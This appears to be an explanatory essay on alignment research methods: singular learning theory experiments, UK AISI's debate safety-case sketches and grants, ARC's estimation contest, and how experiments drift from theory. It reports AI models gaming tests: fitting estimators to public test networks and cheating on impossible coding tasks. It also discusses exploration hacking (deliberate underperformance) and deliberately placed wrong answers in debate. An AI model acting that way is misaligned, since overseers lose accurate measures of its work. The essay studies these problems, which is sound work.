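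Suppose one region has a loss of 0.3 and a λ of 2, while another has a loss of 0.2 and a λ of 10. After 100 examples their free energies are about 39 and 66, so the learner favours the simpler region. After 1,000 they are about 314 and 269, so it favours the more accurate one. The switch comes at around 500 examples and is abrupt because a region's probability falls exponentially with its free energy. With many regions, learning should proceed as a series of such jumps, each to a lower loss and a higher λ.

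This prediction is about Bayesian learners that receive more and more examples. Developers instead train models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss on a small batch of data. No theorem guarantees that SGD goes through the same stages in the same order as a Bayesian learner. Most of the agenda's experiments depend on an analogy between the two processes.

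### A number that experimenters can estimate

Calculating λ exactly takes difficult algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have done it for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues made it possible to estimate a local version for a trained network. This local learning coefficient describes the loss around one setting of the weights. If that setting is a simple solution, small changes to the weights should not raise the loss much.

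Their procedure is a kind of random walk:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Pick a random batch of data and record the loss on it.
3. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pull them slightly back towards the starting point, and add random noise.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. Discard the early part of the walk, before the recorded loss levels off.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at the starting point, and multiply by n / log n.

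With 100,000 examples, the multiplier is about 8,700. If the walk raises the average loss by 0.01, the estimated coefficient is about 87. Each step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step.

The researchers checked the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Miki Aoyagi had already derived the exact coefficient for these networks. Across more than 500 randomly built networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, the estimates closely followed the exact values. This was a demanding test of the sampling, but a linear network with many layers can only compute what one layer could. There are no exact values to compare with for the networks that developers care about.

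The estimate can go wrong in several ways:

- If the steps are too small or the walk is too short, the estimate is too low.
- If the steps are too large, it is too high, or the calculation breaks down.
- If the walk finds a place with lower loss than the starting point, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.
- If the pull back to the start is too strong, it drowns out the shape of the loss.

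Researchers have to adjust these settings for each size of model. The estimator uses the pull in place of the definition's small ball around the solution. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both give the same coefficient under suitable conditions, but they have not proved it. The definition also applies only at a local minimum of the loss, but experimenters routinely use the estimator in the middle of training.

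Comparing estimates between similar models is therefore safer than relying on their absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated coefficient and higher accuracy on new images. This fits the idea that simpler solutions generalise better, but the result was a correlation across training settings, and the theory had not predicted its size.

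The estimator opened the agenda to researchers who don't know any algebraic geometry. Timaeus released it in a Python package with introductory notebooks, so anyone who can train a network can measure the coefficient. The estimator also needs little compute (all the experiments in the 2023 paper took about 470 GPU hours), so researchers could run experiments in parallel.

Exact results have come more slowly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on the coefficient in three-layer networks. The formula requires a smooth (real-analytic) activation function, which excludes ReLU. By then, experimenters had been estimating the coefficient in much deeper networks for more than two years.

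### A prediction that came true for the Bayesian learner

The clearest test of the theory used a network with 18 parameters. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to compress six input features into two numbers and reconstruct the features from those numbers. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five of the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network doesn't represent the sixth feature. In a better solution, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

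In this case, unlike most, the researchers could calculate the coefficients exactly. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of about 0.069, and the hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of about 0.048. The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more parameters (two weights and a bias), each of which adds 0.5.

Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to calculate that a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. They then drew samples from the learner's updated probabilities for ten datasets of each size, and the switch came between 600 and 700 examples. This confirmed the prediction, which could have failed because the formula is exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity.

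They also trained the network with SGD. The loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops, and the plateaus matched solutions from their mathematical classification. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop, as the theory suggests. But no SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that had confirmed the theory for Bayesian learners.

Chen and colleagues responded with a new conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They proposed that whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner makes the same switch at some number of examples. The reverse need not hold, since SGD may have no easy path between two solutions. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. The experiment gave modest feedback to the core, leading the theorists to propose a weaker link between the two kinds of learning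 than equivalence.

### Stages in small transformers

A language model's solutions are not simple polygons, so researchers could not calculate in advance which ones it would pass through. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead tracked the estimated coefficient while training two transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and learned to fit a line to examples in its input. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

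The language model went through these stages:

| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form |
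| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An attention head is a component that passes information from one position in the text to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier, the induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". It relies on an earlier head that records which token came before each token.

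Other researchers had already described induction heads and how they form. Hoogland and colleagues added a way to find the boundaries between training stages without knowing what to look for. They found the same stages, with small variations, when they repeated training from different random starting points. Measures based on the curvature of the loss did not reveal clear boundaries in the smaller transformer.

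However, the theory had not predicted that induction heads would form, or at which step. It had suggested only that flat stretches in the curve would separate meaningful changes. This held in both models, but the test was fairly easy to pass, because something is usually changing during training and the researchers could choose among many measurements. They did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure, or the reverse, and listed a causal test as future work.

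The coefficient fell in the language model's third stage and in two later stages of the smaller transformer. The networks were becoming simpler, whereas in the standard account each jump leads to a higher coefficient. The free energy formula does allow a fall, because a simpler solution with the same loss has lower free energy, but the paper calls a full explanation an open problem. In the smaller transformer, many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, which left other parameters with no effect. This may explain part of the fall. The experiment left theorists to explain when and why training simplifies a network.

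It also changed the agenda's vocabulary. Developmental interpretability began with the idea that structure forms in sudden phase transitions. In the transformers, some of the changes were slow when measured in training steps, and Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology. The new term describes the data better but makes the central claim harder to refute, because any stretch of training between two flat parts of a curve counts as a stage, whereas it is easy to show that a sudden transition is absent.

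### From whole networks to their parts

One number for an entire network can show that something has changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, a 2024 paper on the same small language models, introduced two refinements. Researchers can let the random walk change only the weights of one attention head, or measure the loss on a particular kind of data. With the first refinement, the curves of different heads started out similar and then separated, and each type of head had a distinctive pattern. The second helped show which data each head had specialised in.

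The researchers combined the two and found a circuit they had not known about, the multigram circuit, which Jesse Hoogland discussed in an interview with Filan (2024) in episode *38.2* of the AXRP podcast. This is stronger evidence for the instrument than a match with induction heads, because nobody could have tuned the measurement to find a circuit they had never seen. The theory had not predicted the circuit, although it provided the tool used to find it.

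The next step was to use susceptibilities to relate the network's structure to its training data. In physics, a susceptibility is how much an average quantity responds to a small outside change, such as how strongly a metal becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field. Here the outside change is a slight shift in the mix of training data, and the quantity describes some part of the network. If adding a little more computer code to the data strongly affects one attention head and barely affects the others, that head probably has something to do with code.

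*Patterning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding data that would produce a desired structure. If two algorithms fit the training data equally well, only the λ log n term separates them. The Bayesian learner then favours the one with the lower λ by a factor of about n raised to the difference between the two values. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that is a million to one. A developer who could choose data that lowered the preferred algorithm's λ could, in principle, make the learner choose that algorithm. Such experiments can provide the causal evidence that the transformer study lacked, because researchers choose the intervention first and then see whether the structure follows.

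They still need SGD to respond to the data in roughly the way a Bayesian learner would. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) interprets the measurements more carefully. It treats the neighbourhood of each point in training as a separate small Bayesian model and studies the network through that model, so the measurements make sense even if SGD is a poor imitation of Bayesian learning. However, a description of one point in training does not predict where training will go next without a further assumption. The paper cites six empirical studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the perspective is useful for understanding networks trained with SGD. Usefulness is a lower standard than the one the 18-parameter network met, where an experiment checked a number predicted by the theory.

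Researchers outside the group that introduced the coefficient also discuss and use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a measure of a network's effective complexity near a minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses it to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new examples.

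### What Timaeus wanted to know, and what it claimed

In February 2024, four months after its launch, Timaeus published a progress report that listed the main uncertainties it had started with. Timaeus said that research since the launch had significantly reduced them and that the agenda's basic premises had been validated. Two of the papers the report relied on were mostly or entirely finished before the launch.

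| Uncertainty | Evidence in the progress report | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers estimate the theory's main quantities at a sufficient scale? | Accurate estimates for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters | Whether estimates for other large networks are accurate |
| Do the theory's predictions hold for realistic models, especially language models? | New stages in transformers with 3 million and 50,000 parameters | Whether the theory can predict a stage before anyone observes it |
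| Does structure form in phase transitions, and can researchers detect them? | Yes in the 18-parameter network; "discrete developmental stages" in the transformers | How much important structure forms outside such stages |

The first answer was the most solid. The second was weaker than "validated" suggests, because finding stages consistent with a theory does not confirm its predictions in a language model. Timaeus was more cautious on the third. It expected enough structure, though not all, to form in stages for the approach to be worthwhile.

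Looking back on 2024, Timaeus made the larger claims that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters and that a series of its papers had verified key predictions of the theory. Scaling to that size shows that the calculations are feasible but not that they are accurate, since a model that large has no known coefficient to compare them with. Whether the papers verified key predictions depends on what counts as a prediction. The pentagon's replacement by the hexagon clearly counts, but a curve that levels off near a change that researchers then identify counts only loosely.

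Timaeus also listed structural generalisation as a direction, and expected it to require "nontrivial theoretical progress". Structural generalisation is the study of how a network's internal structure affects its predictions when its inputs change. Developmental interpretability, by contrast, had so far been mostly empirical, since the estimator had let experimenters proceed without waiting for new theory.

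### Skalse's criticism

Introductions to singular learning theory had suggested that it explains why neural networks do well on data they have not seen. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had worked on why networks generalise, argued against this more basic claim.

A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and then recognise new ones. A polynomial with as many parameters, fitted to as many points, would usually make very poor predictions between them. Both are flexible enough to fit the data in many ways, so the network must somehow favour those that also work on new data. In the account that Skalse criticised, this happens because Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, these solutions are simple, and simple solutions generalise.

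He rejected the second step. The coefficient measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, and a badly designed model can represent complicated functions more easily than simple ones. His example was a 15-parameter machine that learns polynomials and, he argued, prefers complicated ones. Murfet agreed that some model of this kind must exist but was not sure that this example worked. Five conditions are listed for both the constant zero and x⁴, so a simple count of the remaining free directions does not separate these two polynomials.

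Lau and colleagues later provided a cleaner example. Their model has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1, and mixes a function that copies the input, with weight w⁸, and a function that looks up its answer in a random table, with weight 1 − w⁸. Even at w = 0.5, the output is 99.6% table, so a large range of settings is nearly as good as the pure table. The table has a learning coefficient of 1/16 and the copy has 1/2, so the learner leans towards the table, although copying is the simpler function by any ordinary standard. They accepted that a bias towards low coefficients can't by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. They suspected, without proof, that the two kinds of simplicity are related in real networks, where the weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial.

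In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet suggested that the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, provided that its assumptions about unlimited data and Bayesian learning are acceptable. He said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people actually use, and that Skalse's complaint about misleading introductions was fair. He saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure. Skalse agreed that it might help there, and had already named grokking as a possible example.

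That left them with little technical disagreement but different views on what to study. Skalse preferred to examine directly how parameters map to functions. A network with randomly chosen weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and he considered SGD roughly similar to picking at random among the weights that fit the data. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied in a comment that such research could itself count as part of singular learning theory.

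Skalse was not worried about the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but another commenter thought many people underestimate it. Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, sometimes memorise the answers instead of learning the rule. The commenter did not think anyone could explain this while treating SGD and Bayesian learning as the same process. The result from the 18-parameter network supports the commenter's view, since SGD failed to make a switch that the Bayesian learner made reliably.

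People who accept the theorems have also criticized the assumption of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that a real network has many parameters and finite data, so the error in the free energy formula could be enormous, even exponential in something like the number of parameters. The formula worked at 600 examples for a network with 18 parameters, but that is little evidence about whether it works for a billion. Nobody can repeat the test at that size because it depended on exact coefficients.

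### How far the evidence reaches towards alignment

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compared AI to the steam engine, which people used before they had the science to prevent its disasters. He argued that a theory relating data to a model's internal structure would help researchers interpret the model after training and help developers align it.

This argument requires that the properties that matter for safety, such as a tendency to seek power, correspond to structures in the network, and that those structures affect the coefficient or the susceptibilities strongly enough for researchers to notice. Researchers must then recognise what they have found, and developers must be able to change it through the training data. The experiments support parts of the later requirements for circuits that handle tokens and repeated patterns, but they did not test whether a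 goal or a deceptive strategy forms in a comparable way.

The second step looks doubtful for measurements of a whole network. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large changes, such as the formation of induction heads, to show up as separate stages, and a model could learn to misbehave in rare circumstances through a much smaller change. Refined coefficients and susceptibilities may be more sensitive, but researchers must first choose which component or data to examine, and they may not think to include the dangerous case.

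The smaller transformer provides the closest thing to a safety result. In two of its later stages, it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. A developer who watched only the ordinary test loss would have seen steady progress, but the estimated coefficient was falling sharply. The researchers found the loss of robustness by looking for changes in those stages, so the measurement helped them search the right part of training. To learn that the change was harmful, they had to test the model on unusual inputs, which they could have done without the theory.

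## Handing out subproblems: safety-case sketches, grants and contests

Timaeus gave other researchers a measuring tool and let them choose what to measure. UK AISI and ARC have tried to hand out some of the theorists' own open problems, so that people who don't know the whole agenda can work on them.

### An argument with gaps

In 2025 UK AISI published a plan that began with a coordination problem. Alignment researchers often can't tell which problem is most urgent, because that depends on what everyone else is doing. They tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect important ones that fall between the two.

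The institute proposed to use safety-case sketches to map the problems. A sketch outlines the argument that a system is safe and lists every claim that somebody still has to prove or measure. The institute expected that many of these gaps could become well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. It could then pay experts in those fields to work on them in parallel.

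Its first sketch covers debate and uses the prover-estimator protocol. A developer who trained a system this way would have to defend four claims:

1. The systems have learned to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the debaters play it well enough.
3. The trained system will behave in much the same way once people use it.
4. Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

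The second claim leads to a theorem that nobody has proved. The prover-estimator protocol guarantees an honest prover a good reward only when her argument is stable, and most real arguments have an unstable step. In other areas, threshold theorems show how to make unstable computations stable. For example, if a step goes wrong 10% of the time, doing it three times and taking the majority result lowers the error rate to 2.8%, provided the errors are independent. The institute wants similar theorems for arguments in ordinary language. A complexity theorist could look for one without knowing how developers will train the debaters.

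A model might withhold its best moves during training, which alignment researchers call exploration hacking. To test the first claim, the institute suggested that experimenters freeze one debater, continue training the other against it, and measure how far the frozen debater's reward falls. If the frozen debater keeps most of its reward, it probably wasn't holding back.

For the third claim, the institute proposed continuing to train the system while people use it. The fourth claim is hard to defend even if the model is almost always right. If 99.9% of a million answers are correct, the thousand wrong ones may do little harm when scattered at random, but a capable model could place them where they do the most harm. One suggestion is to average over many outputs, so that no single answer decides anything important.

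In many alignment experiments, researchers want to know whether a method will work on tasks too hard for people to supervise, but they can only check results on easier ones. A sketch can also help with this, because theorists can use it to argue that the method works on hard tasks if some assumption holds, and experimenters may be able to test that assumption on easier tasks. To test the stability assumption, they would make small changes to the answers of people and models and see how often the conclusion changes. They would still need a reason to believe that harder arguments are equally stable.

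### How ready the problems were

The institute described most of its questions as "parallelizable and modular" and thought that existing problems alone were enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. Pfau, a member of the team, said it wanted to fund as many attempts at each subproblem as possible. He hoped the subproblems would still matter if another oversight method replaced debate.

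One example is eliciting bad contexts, which means finding inputs that would make a model misbehave. Interpretability researchers can work on this without explaining the whole network. Meanwhile, debate theorists can design protocols on the assumption that somebody will solve it, though those protocols will be incomplete until somebody does.

However, the institute acknowledged that many problems on its list were not yet concrete enough to work on. A commenter divided the problems into theorems about particular debate protocols and attempts to make vague ideas precise. The commenter warned that some of the vague ideas could grow as large as the alignment problem, including the systematic error of human judges, because any error could count as systematic in a detailed enough model of people.

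The institute's reply narrowed the problem by assuming that people answer some unknown fraction ε of questions wrongly. Theorists could then look for a protocol that checks whether errors on an unlucky set of questions would reverse the verdict, and reports uncertainty if they would. An outsider can start work on this version, but it took someone who understood debate to state it and to judge that the assumption about people was weak enough to be useful.

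The results so far have been uneven. Chen, Li and Xun repaired the prover-estimator theorem, but none of the experimenters described earlier took up any of three tasks on the institute's list: running prover-estimator debates, measuring stability, and finding out whether obfuscated arguments arise between AI debaters.

### The Alignment Project

Grants give researchers a stronger reason to take up a problem. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (30 July 2025) introduced a global fund of over £15 million. The institute later announced funding for 60 projects.

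The Project covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists problems by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and encourages applicants to go straight to their own field. The areas include learning theory and guarantees for reinforcement learning. In its 2025 plan, the institute also said it wanted to hear from complexity theorists, game theorists, cognitive scientists and people who could run experiments with human participants.

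The fund covers much more than the debate sketch, and applicants may propose projects outside its lists. This breadth fits Kidd's advice to support agendas that fail for different reasons, but it gives the debate theorists less say over the resulting research. The institute warned that some areas were described in more detail only because its staff or their collaborators had worked on them. In those areas, applicants can start with a problem that a theorist has already stated, but in the others they have to formulate the problem first.

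The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to how many will provide feedback to a theoretical core. It is also early to look for such feedback, since the fund opened only in July 2025 and its projects started later.

### ARC's contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a much narrower task. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the problems for which ARC had previously offered prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda. The new contest, which began in May 2026, concerns a problem that ARC had not solved. ARC's algorithm for random networks beats sampling when the networks are wide, but fails as they get deeper. ARC was very confident that somebody could improve the algorithm substantially.

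AIcrowd, which organises online competitions, runs the contest with ARC. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. The organisers compute the reference answers by running each network about a billion times.

A meter counts the arithmetic operations each program uses, so faster hardware gives no advantage. In every phase, the budget equals about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by 0.1 if the program uses less than a tenth. Lower scores are better. A program with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses half its budget scores 1 × 10⁻⁷. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

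The network has changed twice (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| Phase | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May 2026 | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June 2026 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
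| Phase 2, until 17 October 2026 | 1,024 | 16 | 2,200 billion | $100,000 |

Most of the prize money goes to the top three scorers in each phase. First prize is $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. Entrants competing on score can use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. The organisers base the final ranking on networks that no entrant has seen.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also awards $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic contribution. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC asked for new mechanistic ideas that clearly improve performance, and was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or AI-written code that nobody can understand.

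### Sampling wins Phase 1

With eight layers, the leading entries were mostly variants of ARC's algorithm combined with small trained networks, while the best methods with 32 layers were forms of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compiled the methods that entrants had published.

Many of them used the fact that these networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles every output. This let entrants handle the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over a sphere. In theory, this reduces the expected error by about a third compared with the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. One entrant proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no fixed set of this many directions can do more than about 0.023% better unless it gives some directions negative weight.

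Other entrants looked for neurons that are almost always on or almost always off. These are easy to calculate, so most of the computing can go to the uncertain ones. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes giving up on an analytic estimator and switching to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

Outsiders produced good scores and a theorem within a few months, but most of this work concerned the approach that ARC hopes to replace. The two entries in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* show the conflict between scoring well and using a mechanistic method. The entry aimed at the score used the evenly spread directions and scored about 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The mechanistic entry scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times worse.

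The mechanistic entry started from ARC's cumulant propagation. It rebuilt the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances, instead of tracking them in full. In the team's tests at 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than the error of ARC's third-order method, but about eight times the error of the evenly spread samples.

This result is less discouraging for ARC than the ranking suggests. According to jamesrahenry's census, the calculation itself takes about 0.5 billion operations, the equivalent of 120 runs of the network. Averaging 120 random runs would give an error more than 100 times larger. But the method can't use the rest of the budget to become more accurate. The matching sampling principle requires an estimator that does at least as well as sampling at every level of accuracy, so a method that works only for small budgets does not confirm it.

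To measure how much improvement was possible, one team replaced quantities inside an estimator with their true values and recorded how far the error fell. Even with exact means and covariances at every layer, the estimator would have finished only about fifth in the contest. This sets a limit on the accuracy of any method, current or future, that tracks only those quantities, at least for this kind of network.

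jamesrahenry reports that two teams independently improved a simple formula by multiplying its estimates by about 0.992, which cut the error to roughly a third. According to an earlier edition of *A technique census of Phase 1*, the corrected formula matched full third-order propagation with a five-hundredth of the compute. Nobody has derived the 0.992 factor, so the experiment has given theorists something to explain, which may be worth more to them than a slightly better sampler.

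### A wider network for Phase 2

After Phase 1, the organisers made the network four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd said this would make cumulant-based methods more competitive. The choice makes sense for a contest meant to develop such methods, since ARC's theorem concerns wide networks. But if a mechanistic method wins Phase 2, that won't show that such methods can handle the greater depth at which they lost in Phase 1.

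jamesrahenry's own measurements suggest how much the choice matters. The depth at which sampling overtakes the analytic method rose from about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide to more than 48 in networks 1,024 wide. This agrees in direction with the conjecture by Wu and colleagues that their method's error grows with depth and shrinks with width.

The most detailed account of a Phase 2 entry is *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo. It describes an estimator that ranked around tenth in September. ARC's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget on this network, so 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to need less computation while giving the same result. 504aldo then added an approximation of one set of fourth-order terms. These were close to a fixed multiple of the covariances at each layer, so approximating them took almost no extra computation.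 Adding them halved the error. The final score was 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 200 times better than sampling on the same network.

The post includes the code and 25 failed ideas, with measurements and usually an explanation. Other entrants began using the code immediately. One reader counted 13 exact copies on the leaderboard, and another entrant improved the score by about 3.5% by changing one setting in the matrix multiplication. A third tested the rule about fixed multiples and reported that it failed in deeper layers. They had measured a different object, but the exchange exposed a mistake in the write-up, which 504aldo corrected.

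This entry is closer to what ARC wants than the Phase 1 samplers are. It indicates which terms of ARC's algorithm matter and leaves open the specific question of why the fixed multiple works. But even here, the score is a poor guide to theoretical progress. After the main improvements in accuracy, 504aldo halved the score again by cutting the compute the calculation needed, without reducing the error.

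### AI models and the meter

Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and read the results. Henry (2026) disclosed in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* that Claude had also proposed experiments and drafted the paper. Nearly every write-up from the last weeks of Phase 1 contained a similar disclosure, according to jamesrahenry, and the author of an 82-page report had never opened a code editor.

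ARC had encouraged this. It thought researchers could now make progress on some of its core problems by repeatedly improving a metric, which language models were quickly getting better at doing. It was less sure that it would learn anything general from entries written mostly by models.

A program that can improve a score can also do so by cheating. One entrant noticed a suspiciously good score and found that a model had fitted its estimator to the public test networks. Another found an operation that the meter undercounted, which roughly doubled the available computation, and reported it to the organisers. AIcrowd also removed two leading scores that no published method could explain. For Phase 2, it banned all computation that the meter can't count.

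When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still checking the Phase 1 entries on new networks and had not announced the winners. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and one participant said its results were due on 15 November. The entries have already led the organisers to redesign the contest. Any effect on ARC's algorithm or conjecture may come only after the theorists have studied the write-ups, which for Phase 2 are due on 24 October.

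### What the theorists have to do

The three methods take up the theorists' time at different stages.

| | Published problems | Grants | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precise the task must be | Precise enough for an outsider to start | A research question is enough | An exact task with an automatic score |
| Theorists' main work | Dividing the argument and defining terms | Choosing projects and using the results | Designing the task and studying the best entries |
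| Who can take part | Anyone | People with a convincing proposal | Anyone who can write a program or direct a model to write one |
| What success shows | Somebody has closed one gap, if the result fits the sketch's assumptions | Depends on the project | Somebody has found a better estimate for one kind of network |

A contest saves the most time once it is running. Phase 1 had 311 entrants, but AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says that ARC planned to review only about the top ten submissions for the algorithmic prize, leaving the rest to the grader. A good mechanistic idea may therefore go unnoticed if the entry scores poorly. Score prizes also give entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. One entrant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost all without a public explanation.

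A contest takes much more work beforehand. ARC could write this task only because it had already set the goal of outperforming sampling. Without that goal, it would have had no automatic score and would have had to judge every entry itself.

### Can outsiders do only the easy parts?

Sceptics could object that theorists only hand out the parts they already understand. ARC's contest partly supports this objection. ARC ultimately wants to analyse trained networks, but the contest uses random ones, which have no learned structure to explain. Some entrants asked for a contest with trained networks. ARC replied that this would be harder to design, because entrants could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers. Such a program might win without explaining anything.

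But outsiders can already attempt hard problems, because somebody has stated them clearly. ARC had not solved the problem of depth when it started the contest. ARC's 432-parameter network is small, public and still unexplained. UK AISI's open problems include whether constructing a good estimator for debate must take exponential time.

A problem is harder to hand out when part of the task is defining it. For example, UK AISI wants a formal definition of honesty because its debate protocols currently aim at correct answers. It considers honesty necessary for correctness but not sufficient, so a theorem about honesty might need weaker conditions than one about correctness. An outsider can propose a definition, but somebody who knows the protocols has to work out whether it would allow weaker conditions and still be useful for safety. ARC's search for a way to describe what training puts into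 a network's weights is hard to hand out for the same reason. More grants or AI models could produce many more proposals for either problem, but the theorists would have to examine each one because no grader can yet do it for them.

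## How experimental work loses touch with the theory it was meant to serve

ARC's contest became a competition to improve sampling, the method ARC hopes to replace, until the organisers changed the network. A whole research agenda can drift from its purpose in the same way for years.

Experimental work drifts away from theory for at least four reasons. Experimenters replace the quantity they care about with one they can measure, publication rewards better scores, experiments finish faster than theory, and urgent problems take staff away.

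### Four causes of drift

Experimenters often can't measure the quantity a theory is about, so they measure a stand-in. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers can't avoid this. They can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Instead, they test its honesty, examine its internal activity or study weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they are worried about.

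In debate research, hiding a passage from the judge stands in for the judge's lack of ability. In developmental interpretability, the estimated local learning coefficient stands in for the true value, which nobody can calculate in a large network. A stand-in does little damage as long as people keep asking whether it tracks the original quantity. The trouble starts when they work on improving the stand-in itself, because they may find ways to raise the number without changing the original quantity.

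Publication makes this worse, because a paper that raises a familiar score is easy to compare with earlier work, while a paper about whether the score means anything is harder to judge. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando makes this complaint about research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for years, and describes a typical paper as one that modifies a known attack and reports a 5% improvement. He also points out that researchers who test defences still use the original version of GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its slightly better successors. If even other jailbreak researchers don't use the improved attacks, they probably aren't learning much from them.

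Experiments can drift away from theory without any bad incentive, simply because the two move at different speeds. Suppose theorists revise their main theorem every two years and an experiment takes four months. Six experiments in a row will test the same version, and an experiment that starts just before a revision will end after the theorists have dropped the version it tests. Debate nearly provided an example. Anyone who started measuring the stability of arguments when the prover-estimator preprint appeared would have used a definition that the theorists replaced 13 months later.

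Automation could widen this gap. Resolution believes that coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, but that models still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which definitions to use. AI systems are also getting better at proofs, which may speed up parts of the theory, but this helps more with proving theorems somebody has already stated than with deciding whether they are the right ones.

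The remaining cause is urgent problems with current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. A company that sells such a model has to address this soon, but it can keep postponing work on a gap in a proof about superintelligence.

Resolution argues that this pull has already narrowed safety research at AI companies. It believes this research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, and warns that a researcher who joins a company to try something different may find the more urgent work hard to resist. Its founders gave this argument as a reason for staying independent and did not count the companies' projects, so it is better evidence of what experienced researchers believe than of how narrow the work is. They worry about the same pull in their own organisation, so they plan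 to give research directors substantial autonomy and to support other independent groups.

Moving people to urgent work can be the right decision, but it becomes drift if the work is still named after a theory it no longer tests.

### The small-perturbation game

Research on adversarial examples has a long enough record to test these explanations. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, showed one to alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier recognised a photograph of a cat with 88% confidence. After changes that people could hardly see, it labelled the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

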